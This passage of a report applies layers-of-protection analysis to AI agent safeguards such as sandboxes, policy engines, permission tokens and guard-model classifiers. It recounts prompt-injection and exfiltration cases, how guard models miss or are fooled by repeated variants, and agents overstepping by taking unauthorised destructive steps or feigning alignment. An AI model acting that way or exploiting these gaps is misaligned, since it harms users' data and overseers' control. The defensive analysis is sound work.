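Let c be the chance that a direct attack takes over the control system, and s the chance that one takes over the safety system. Let x be the chance that an intruder in the control system gets from there into the safety system, and y the chance of the reverse. In simplified notation, the chance that attackers take over both is:

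P(both) = cs + cx + sy − cs(x + y)

The term cs covers two separate break-ins. The terms cx and sy cover a single break-in that spreads, and the last part removes double counting. Without the connection, x and y are zero, so only the ordinary product cs remains.

Tantawy and colleagues estimated c at 0.033 and y at 0.2813. They chose 0.003 for s and 0.0426 for x as limits that the safety system's designers would have to meet. With these values, the chance of losing both systems is about 0.0023. Multiplying the two systems' overall chances of compromise would give about 0.00015, which is roughly 16 times too low. Separate break-ins to the two systems account for only about 4% of the chance of losing both, and attacks that spread from one system to the other account for nearly all the rest.

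Ordinary LOPA would require the reactor's safety system to reduce the risk 113-fold, but including the attacks raises the requirement to about 500-fold. Both figures fall within SIL 2, so an engineer who looked only at the SIL could miss the difference. If direct attacks on the safety system succeed with a probability above about 0.0067, the risk from attacks alone exceeds the target, and even hardware that never breaks can't meet it.

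The same reasoning can be adapted to an agent, with the model as the control system and the policy engine as the safety system. If the agent can edit the file that contains the engine's rules, x is close to 1, and anyone who can mislead the agent can also get past the engine. Making the file read-only for the agent lowers x. Intruders can reach a plant's safety system too, as the Triton attack of 2017 showed.

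The method's weak point is the source of its probabilities. Valve failure rates come from records of many similar valves, but for attacks, Tantawy and colleagues had to combine experience from their own break-in attempts with a public database of software flaws. They offer the resulting figures only as illustrations. They suggest estimating the frequency of insider attacks from the number of employees with access and their working hours. They concede that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack, because that depends on how well known the company is and on world events. The results are also sensitive to small changes. When they assumed an s of 0.004 instead of 0.003 for the finished design, the required reduction rose to 643-fold, even though x had fallen to 0.03.

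Better records would not fully solve this, because an attacker, unlike a faulty valve, can wait until the alarm is broken, test the defences and repeat whatever works. Once an attacker finds wording that fools a guard model, the model's PFD against that wording is close to 1, whatever its average was in testing. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* explicitly warns that its figures offer no protection against an attacker who adapts. Even the guaranteed limit of 0.1 in the earlier example assumes that each layer still misses only one action in ten under attack. Cyber LOPA therefore seems more useful for finding connections to cut than for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

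### Layers that each check something different

In some architectures, the layers don't back one another up. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it, without disturbing anyone's rest.

Before the robot observes its surroundings, a user layer checks the AI model's plan against the caregiver's intentions, the home's rules and ethical limits. An operational layer then uses sensors to check whether conditions are suitable, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls the movement itself, limiting the force of the robot's arm and stopping it if somebody steps into the corridor. Each layer guarantees something that the next one assumes. The operational layer, for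 example, assumes that the plan it receives includes only rooms the caregiver may send the robot to.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that safety requires at least three such stages because the necessary information becomes available at different times: the rules in advance, the state of the corridor only on arrival, and the arm's path only as it moves. They reply to the objection that one program could make all three checks in turn by saying that such a program would really be three layers with hidden boundaries, so nobody could test the layers separately. This is reasonable advice about testing, but it makes the claim that three layers are necessary almost impossible to refute. An agent that only handles files has no arm to control and might need just two of the stages.

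The robot is safe only if all three layers work. With the illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the chances of failure are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. If no two layers ever fail together, these chances add up to 0.23, so the probability of a safe task is 0.77. This is the minimum when only the individual figures are known. If the layers are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 0.787. It could be as high as 0.90 if the first and third layers fail only when the second does.

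If each layer could prevent the accident by itself, as in a LOPA, harm would occur only if all three failed. If their failures were independent, the probability of that would be 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.0004. With the same three failure probabilities, a robot could therefore fail about once in five tasks or once in 2,500, depending on how the layers are arranged. Describing an agent's safeguards as "three layers of protection" is ambiguous unless the arrangement is specified.

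Overlapping failures also have opposite effects in the two arrangements. They make backup layers more dangerous, but they spoil fewer tasks when every layer has to succeed. Bensalem and colleagues warn that more joint failure makes one of their bounds look better while the true risk rises. This holds only if the shared cause also makes individual layers fail more often. If each layer's failure rate stays the same, the true risk falls.

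Bensalem and colleagues' worked example has other problems. One formula adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the minimum of 0.77, which gives 0.830. They present this as a lower bound, but their exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826. The formula is actually an upper bound, because it doesn't correct for tasks on which all three layers fail. Another calculation, which assumes that each layer works better on plans that the earlier layers have approved, gives 0.857. They call both 0.826 and 0.857 exact, but both values can't be right for the same robot. These mistakes don't affect the guaranteed minimum, which they consider the most usable figure in the near term.

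The robot's designers can't make up for a weak layer by improving the others. If the operational layer's success rate fell to 0.75, raising the other two to 0.99 would still leave a guaranteed minimum of only 0.73. Each layer needs its own backup. If each had an independent second safeguard with a PFD of 0.1, their chances of failure would fall to 0.005, 0.010 and 0.008, and the guaranteed minimum would rise to 0.977.

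Attackers could also invalidate these figures. The 0.90 for the operational layer assumes ordinary conditions and a purpose-built checker. For comparison, the paper cites a test in which leading language models failed to recognise about 12% of plainly worded out-of-scope requests and about 71% of disguised ones.

### Seven alignment techniques and their common weaknesses

A developer may also combine several alignment techniques, which aim to make the model itself behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these techniques would fail for the same reasons. They point out that ten techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failure, would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if their failures were independent, but a 0.1 chance if they always failed together.

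Their study includes no experiments. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They then used published research to argue which failure modes affect each technique.

Three of the seven techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from an AI model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The other four are less conventional. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard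 tasks among weaker AI systems and trains stronger ones on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
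| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
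| Models apply their alignment training in dangerous ways to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have almost the same weaknesses, so a developer who combined all three would gain much less than from three techniques with different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation, which affects six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining the two, though they note that nobody has yet shown debate working in a highly capable general system.

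A table like this can identify likely common causes before anyone has data, much as a list of coupling factors does for valves, but it can't supply a β. A technique that would fail one time in fifty under some condition gets the same mark as one that would nearly always fail, and the table doesn't show how likely the condition is. Two techniques with the same weakness might also fail on different occasions. Some of the marks are debatable on the paper's own reasoning. For instance, its text suggests iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but its table marks the technique as safe from both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

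For an isolated agent, six of the seven techniques would only change how the model itself behaves. Since the model counts as the ordinary control system, even a well-chosen combination of them would be credited with at most one tenfold reduction in risk. Scientist AI is the exception, because in principle it could also serve as a separate guardrail for another agent. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other safeguards around a finished model, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key open question whether the protective layers of agent systems fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

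## Limits enforced outside the model, and what proofs about them cover

Some safeguards work without the cooperation of an agent's model. An operating system can block access to a file regardless of why the model requested it, and a bank can reject a transfer without knowing that the request came from a model. These safeguards check each action against a preset limit, so a document that misleads the model doesn't change what they allow. Some work is lost because a fixed limit also blocks harmless actions that its author did not foresee.

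### Sandboxes and blocked networks

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two sandboxes that run on users' own machines. Claude Code uses features of macOS and Linux to let its commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and to block all network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices). The virtual machine can reach only a settings folder and the folder that the user chose to share. Passwords stay in the real computer's keychain, which commands in the virtual machine can't reach.

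Cowork can also share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. An instruction such as "never delete client files" receives almost no credit in a layers of protection analysis (LOPA), but sharing the folder without permission to delete enforces much the same rule without relying on the model. An agent that can change a file can presumably still overwrite it with nonsense.

A sandbox protects only against what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands the model runs, but not the agent's other built-in tools, its tool servers or its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically. To cover those, the user has to run the whole program inside a sandbox. Capable agents also sometimes get past weak sandboxes.

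Blocking the network by default is probably the most valuable single rule for an office with confidential files, because the agent can't leak files over a network it can't use. If the model runs on the same machine as the agent, the rule can be simple and have no exceptions. But most agents need to reach a few addresses, and each exception permits more than it seems to. Cowork's network filter checked only where traffic was going, and it had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the shared folder could therefore make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account.

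Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything anyone can do there, and added a filter that rejects requests without the session's own credentials. It also noted that the failure was in a part it had written itself, while the widely used virtual-machine and sandbox software around it had not failed. An office that writes its own filter should probably expect that filter to be the part that fails.

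Limits like these matter most when the harmful instruction looks legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send a file of passwords off the machine. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking network access or access to the password file would have stopped the theft even when Claude followed the instruction.

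### Permissions and rules for single actions

A permission token sets a narrower boundary for each action than a sandbox, which usually sets one boundary for a whole session. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), software outside the model issues a signed token for one kind of action on one resource. The paper's sample token for a bank transfer allows a single payment and expires after 30 seconds. The agent has no standing permission to make payments, so an attacker who takes control of the model through hostile text doesn't gain that permission either.

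An agent may finish with a resource long before a timed permission expires, or need it for longer. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore ties each permission to a subtask. In one example, a coding agent changing one file finds it must edit a second. The monitor grants access to the second file and withdraws it once the tests pass. Santos-Grueiro compared this monitor with one that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. After the subtasks had closed, the monitor that withdrew permissions rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old one, while the other allowed all ten. This result follows almost directly from the design, but it shows how much access remains when a monitor doesn't withdraw permissions.

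Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing a policy engine's rules. Each request is evaluated separately, so the same request always gets the same answer (InfoQ, 2026). This makes decisions easy to audit, but many useful rules concern sequences of actions. Rules written in Amazon's newer language, Dogwood, can require approval before an action, cap a running total, or forbid contact with outsiders once the agent has accessed confidential data.

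An isolated office needs rules of this kind because no outside party will connect the events for it. But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a Dogwood rule can use only the history of one "policy session". If an agent reads a confidential file on Monday and sends an email in a new session on Thursday, the rule might not link the two. Amazon's engine blocks an action unless some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. It also has a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, which is useful for trying out new rules. Somebody may forget to switch enforcement back on, so the office's proof tests should check that it is on.

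AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a stricter approach. The agent writes its scripts in a small language that can access the computer only through specific operations, and the software checks each one against a Cedar policy. This leaves fewer routes to guard, but it doesn't work for agents that have to run ordinary programs.

These checks can also be combined so that an action must pass all of them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) requires an action to have a permission, fall within the limits of the current task, be approved by a rule or a person, and fit within the remaining budget. A person's approval can't make up for a missing permission, which protects the office from a reviewer who approves requests too readily, at least for actions that nobody authorised the agent to take.

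### Spending caps and limits held by others

Unlike the other limits, a spending cap reduces the size of an accident more than its likelihood. An agent that can pay out at most €1,000 a day can still make a wrong payment, but it can't lose more than €1,000 in a day. In a LOPA, the firm could then use the target for a small loss, which it can tolerate more often than a ruinous one. Rate limits on emails or deletions similarly reduce the size of other kinds of harm, and they give people time to notice a problem.

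The software that keeps the count can run outside the office. The EBA, the European Union's banking authority, cites a rule that lets customers ask their bank to cap instant transfers in euros, per day or per transaction. The bank needs to know the amount and the payee to make any transfer, so the cap gives it no new information about the firm's clients. The cap also works however the agent came to propose the payment, and whether or not the office's own safeguards are running.

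A limit of €1,000 per transaction allows ten payments of €900, while a daily limit of €1,000 allows only one. The customer can also change the limit at any time. This is convenient for people, but an agent that can use the account that sets the limit can raise it before paying. A person therefore has to keep that login, preferably on another device.

### One payment from request to result

Suppose a law firm's agent has to pay an expert witness's invoice for €800. The firm uses AgentCap with the sample banking rules in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's paper, and its bank caps transfers at €1,000 a day. The payment would go through these steps:

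1. The model writes a request to use the payment tool, with an account number, an amount and a declared purpose such as "pay bill". So far this is only text.
2. The harness passes the request to AgentCap's wrapper, which stands in front of the tool.
3. The policy engine makes seven checks. The agent must not be under suspension, the tool must be in the catalogue, the account number must come from a trusted source, and the purpose must be on the permitted list. The agent's trust score must be at least 0.8, it must already have permission to read the balance, and the new permission must not complete a forbidden combination.
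4. If all seven checks succeed, the engine signs a token for one payment within 30 seconds.
5. A separate gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining uses and whether the token matches the request. It then forwards the request to the payment tool.
6. The bank compares the amount with what remains of the day's cap, and pays or refuses.

The third check in step 3 is the main defense against fraud. If the account number appears in the user's instruction or in a trusted record, the payment can proceed. If it appears only in the invoice, the engine blocks the payment, because anyone could have sent the invoice. The rule also blocks payment to a genuine expert whom the firm has never paid before, until somebody enters the number by hand.

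The sample rules protect against a wrong recipient but not a wrong amount. If the invoice lists €8,000 instead of €800, the request can pass all seven checks and receive a valid token. Only the bank's cap would then stop the payment. An owner who looked only at the number of checks might not notice this reliance on a single limit held by another organisation.

A blocked request also lowers the agent's trust score by 30%, from its starting value of 0.8 to 0.56. After three denials, the score falls to 0.274 and AgentCap suspends the agent. This limits how many variants of a blocked action the agent can try. But each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. With these settings, an agent denied once would need 79 normal outcomes before it could make payments again. A firm that pays many new experts would probably change the settings, which would weaken the protection.

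### Undoing what the checks let through

The usual way to return an agent's files to a safe state is to restore a snapshot, a copy saved before the agent acted. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that taking snapshots and restoring them after failures slowed its agent by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. This delay is acceptable for most office work.

Snapshots restore less than users might assume. According to *AgentRewind* (2026), a rewind doesn't undo network requests, calls to outside services, or data stored by programs running outside the agent's folder. Even inside the folder, the system doesn't restore empty directories or most file permissions. If the folder is itself a code repository, a rewind restores the working files but leaves the recorded history as the agent changed it. Only two of the 82 test tasks used such a folder, but a user who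 relied on the history as a backup could find it still altered after a rewind.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, calls rollback the rarest of the capabilities it examined and finds that undoing outside effects is rarer still. An agent can sometimes undo an action, for example by shutting down a cloud server it rented, but someone has to program each reversal in advance. After a crash, the office may not know whether a request took effect. Zhang's system marks such a request as unknown and doesn't send it again. This avoids paying the same bill twice, but a person then has to find out what happened.

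Classifying actions by whether they can be reversed helps a guard decide which ones to hold back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five levels. On recorded runs, a guard that used their levels held back the relevant action in all 29 successful attacks it could trace, compared with 18 for a guard that distinguished only reading from writing. It added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. The levels are still uncertain, because only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved matched Waghmare and Sufi's own. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a sensible order of work for file systems and other settings: showing people what the agent changed, making as much as possible reversible, and holding back the actions that can't be reversed.

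### Tether: run the command first, then decide

Another option is to let a command run but hold back its effects until a policy engine has examined them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run commands on Linux. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, because a short line can start a script that opens files and network connections. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable layer that collects its file changes, while a local proxy holds its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all of them, Tether saves the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

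The policy tracks confidentiality with labels. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report labelled public. Once the agent copies a sensitive inventory into the report, the report's label changes to sensitive, and Tether blocks the same upload command. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate copies. Tether can't track data inside a running program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it may contain data from the first. This causes some false alarms but misses fewer leaks.

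Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, which can check mathematical proofs. They proved general facts about the language, such as that adding a permissive rule never cancels an existing prohibition. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests, including that data labelled secret never reaches an outside host and that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges. The proofs hold for every starting state and for sequences of permitted actions of any length, which testing could not establish.

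A test of the whole system replayed recorded agent runs from two coding benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, but it also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to. In another 17, it had read files marked as secret or sensitive, often through a broad search.

Even if the 344 attacks were independent, the perfect score would show only that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) was below about 0.009, with 95% confidence. The attacks aren't independent, since 199 of them came from a benchmark with just four attack goals. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by running it on benchmark recordings, which probably made the false alarm rate lower than it would be elsewhere. If an agent proposes one harmful action in a hundred thousand tasks, a false alarm rate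 of 4.7% means that about 4,700 harmless tasks are blocked for each harmful action proposed.

The attacks outside Tether's scope matter more. Some runs used databases or background programs that Tether can't yet follow, though it can block such activity altogether. Stopping others would have required judging content, such as whether the agent's change to a file it was allowed to edit was malicious. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need such judgement, which no policy engine of this kind can provide. If a quarter of an office's harmful actions were like that, the engine's overall PFD would be at least 0.25, despite its perfect record on the rest. It is better to analyse each kind of accident separately, giving the engine substantial credit against leaks of labelled files but none against a false statement in a brief.

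### AgentCap and FORGE: how much work the rules cost

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap against prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a document or message to redirect the agent. They used two benchmarks, AgentDojo (949 attacked runs) and InjecAgent (1,054). They wrote the AgentDojo rules from descriptions of the tools and ordinary tasks, and finalized them before the test.

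In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) also used AgentDojo. Their system, FORGE, builds a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language. One rule blocks an external message if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. A second rule defines "depends on" by tracing the graph backwards through any number of steps, so indirect influence counts too.

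FORGE compares two sets of rules. The stricter set forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The more flexible set checks whether the user asked for the action and where the action's details came from. In the FORGE results below, the baseline agent already had a simple defence, a repeated reminder of the user's request.

| System and model | Benchmark | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
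|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |
| FORGE, flexible rules, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% | 21.2 points |
| FORGE, strict rules, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.6% | 50.5 points |

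The strict rules prevented only slightly more attacks than the flexible ones, but under them the agent could finish just a third of its ordinary tasks, so an office would soon switch them off. AgentCap appears to interfere with ordinary tasks much less, but the two systems started from very different attack rates, so the table doesn't show which is better.

If every attack that would otherwise succeed counts as a demand, AgentCap's results with GPT-4o imply a PFD of about 0.11 on AgentDojo and 0.37 on InjecAgent. With GPT-5.4, both figures are zero. The attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o either aimed only at the agent's written answer, which AgentCap doesn't control, or used an argument or data field that the rules had left unprotected. Those gaps remained with GPT-5.4, but no attack got through them in these tests. AgentCap's measured reliability therefore depended partly on the model it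 was guarding, which weakens the case for treating it as an independent layer. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

Rules can also improve an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues turned the written policies of a simulated airline into Datalog and returned an explanation to the agent whenever FORGE blocked an action. The average share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because the agents corrected mistakes that would otherwise have gone through. In a simulated shop, the gain was only about one percentage point. In a third test, FORGE stopped all 40 of the unauthorised database queries that agents had made without it, and the agents still answered every question correctly. A policy engine seems to suit clear business rules better than open-ended office tasks.

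### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a policy engine shows that the engine's rules have certain consequences, but not that they are the rules the office needs. Tether's theorem about secret data, for example, applies only to files labelled "secret". If a lawyer saves a privileged memo in an unlabelled folder, the agent could send it to a permitted host without violating any of the seven properties.

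Software can find some faults in a set of rules. AgentCap's checker found that two contradictory conditions in one of AgentCap's own sample policies made it impossible ever to delete a customer's record. But a checker can't detect that a needed rule is missing. Palumbo and colleagues let users state rules in ordinary language and have an AI model translate them into Datalog. They warn that the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, so whoever accepts it still has to read it.

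Correct rules can also permit harmful actions. An agent allowed to edit a draft brief can insert a false citation, and an agent allowed to send invoices can send an incorrect one. Enforcing a rule against these mistakes would require recognising them, which takes a person or a guard model.

A proof also describes a simplified version of the computer, which can differ from the real one. Tether's proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy", but unproved software has to recognise a copy among thousands of operating system calls. When Sistla and colleagues set an adversarial agent against an early version, about 40% of its attacks succeeded, partly because this software failed to detect certain ways of linking files. None of those attacks contradicted the proofs. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded in the same test. FORGE's guarantee similarly holds only if the system intercepts every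 relevant action and records true facts about each one.

Every proof depends on a trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For Tether, this includes the Linux kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy and Lean itself. Lean can have faults too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a file-compression program that had been proved correct. In more than 105 million automated trials, an AI agent found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and another fault in an unproved part of the program.

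In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported that the compiled version of one text-handling function in Lean, a proof assistant, gave a different answer from the function's logical definition. Because of this contradiction, Lean could accept a proof of anything, including a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel that checks proofs was sound, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. The false proof worked only because it made the extra assumption that the compiler was correct. Lean lists such assumptions on request, and an owner who buys a "proved" safeguard should ask for that list.

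Proofs are still useful. The parts of the compression program that had been proved correct held up very well, and a proof removes whole classes of error that tests might never encounter. In LOPA terms, a proof can justify great confidence in one component, but the layer's PFD still has to account for failures in the labels, the translation and the trusted base.

### Where to put a safeguard

Several layers on one computer may share most of their trusted base. A sandbox, a policy engine and a snapshot store all depend on the same kernel, hardware and administrator's account, however different their code. Suppose each has a PFD of 0.01 and they fail independently, except that in one case in a thousand something disables every layer on the computer. The joint PFD is then about 0.001 instead of one in a million, and adding a fourth layer on the same computer would hardly change it. Adding an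 independent limit outside that computer, even one with a PFD of 0.1, would reduce the joint PFD to about 0.0001.

This suggests ranking safeguards by how far they are from the agent. The order below is inferred from the trusted bases of the systems described above and is not an established scale.

| Placement, from least to most separate | Example | What it still shares with the agent | What it can examine |
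|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | Checks inserted into the harness | Program, memory, user account and machine | Every request and its history |
| Same machine | Operating-system sandbox or virtual machine | Hardware and administrator, often the kernel | Files, commands and network traffic |
| Separate device | Firewall or backup store with its own login | Office network and perhaps the same administrator | Traffic that passes through it, or copies of files |
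| Separate organisation | Bank's transfer cap | Very little, if the agent can't change the settings | Only its own transactions |

Checks in the harness are the easiest to install. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness for local agents that separates the actions the model proposes from those the host authorises, and it claims no formal guarantee. FORGE also inserts its checks into the agent's software, but they don't cover a network connection that bypasses the functions it watches. A sandbox outside the process can catch that connection. A virtual machine is a stronger boundary than a sandbox that shares the computer's kernel.

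A remote safeguard has less information about the actions it checks. When Anthropic repaired Cowork's network filter, it put the new check inside the virtual machine, because the origin of a request could be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looked the same as any other customer's. The virtual machine also prevented companies' own security software from monitoring what the agent was doing. A bank has even less context, and will let through any wrong payment below the cap.

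Limits that look separate can also share a weakness. A lawyer who works alone may manage the laptop, the firewall and the bank account with passwords saved in one browser. If the agent can use that browser, all three limits depend on what the agent does there. Keeping the firewall and bank passwords off the laptop would separate the limits again and cost nothing.

Other organisations can limit only the agent actions that pass through them, such as payments and emails. When an agent changes case files on the laptop it runs on, no other organisation is involved, so the most independent safeguard an office can readily set up is a backup on another device that accepts new copies from the laptop but does not let the laptop delete old ones.

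## Controlled tests of layers that rely on a model's judgement

A guard model reads the user's request along with the command, so it can assess whether a permitted action is sensible, which fixed limits can't do. But it makes mistakes, so its value in a layers of protection analysis (LOPA) depends on how often it misses dangerous actions in tests.

### How a guard model checks an action

The harness pauses each proposed action and sends the guard model a record of the action and instructions for judging it. The guard returns a verdict, and the harness either runs the action or blocks it and notifies the agent. A permission classifier is a guard model that replaces the user who would otherwise approve each action. On an isolated machine, the guard has to be an open-weight model that shares memory and processing time with the agent, so the office has a reason to choose a small one.

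Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because that model is hosted, a fully isolated office can't use the classifier but could copy its design. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. Tools that only read or search run without a check, and so do edits inside the folder, which the user can review and reverse later.

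The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving something, and keeps hostile text in a web page or document from reaching the classifier directly. However, if the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

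Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made it worse at catching dangerous actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to block when in doubt and answers only yes or no. If it flags the action, the same model processes the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested the first stage alone and the two stages together on three sets of actions.

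| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent is trying to do its job but takes a dangerous step that the user didn't authorise. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also approves roughly a tenth of the overeager actions that the first stage rightly flagged.

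For an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, the first stage alone would raise 85 false alarms and the two stages together would raise four. Hardly any office would tolerate 85, but an office could use the strict first stage alone for the few irreversible actions, such as emails and payments, and both stages for everything else.

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, even the two stages together raise about 48 false alarms for each danger they stop.

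When the classifier blocks an action, the harness tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness hands control to the user, or ends the process if there is no user. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that kept trying variants would still get one through within three attempts about 43% of the time.

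### Miss rates as candidate PFDs

A guard's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it fails to stop, can be read as the layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD). Anthropic's classifier would then have a PFD of 0.17 against overeager actions and 0.057 against data leaks. The first figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.30. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

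A larger test gave a similar result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of these commands, which gives a candidate PFD of 0.11. The testers blocked far fewer.

Results are much worse when the user's wishes are unclear. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of four routine tasks, such as deleting old code branches and cancelling jobs. The test's 128 requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the setting was. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%.

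The published counts imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier, presumably because a standing rule had already allowed them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 it examined, or 70%. Another AI model graded the actions, with some human checking, and a different grader might have judged some of them differently because the requests were so vague. Still, an office whose staff write short, vague instructions should expect a miss rate higher than 0.17.

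In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) measured a different guard on a wider range of office work. They wrote 400 scenarios about payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration, and ran four hosted models through each one under four conditions, for 6,400 runs in all.

| Condition | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| No guard | 10.6% |
| Guard checks only the agent's text | 8.1% |
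| Guard checks each tool call before it runs | 7.7% |
| Guard checks each tool call and the agent can revise its plan | 7.1% |

False alarms stayed near 2%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Verma and colleagues describe the last result as a 33% reduction in unsafe actions, which is a PFD of 0.67. The check without plan revision has a PFD of 0.73. Even the modest alarm on the petrol tank had a PFD of 0.1.

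The 0.73 is also imprecise. Every rate for a single model is a whole multiple of 1 in 250, which suggests that only 250 of the 400 scenarios were scored for each model. In that case, the true PFD could lie anywhere between about 0.55 and 0.96. The measured PFD also varied with the agent, from 0.58 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A PFD therefore describes a guard paired with a particular agent, and an office that changes its agent can't assume that the old figure still applies.

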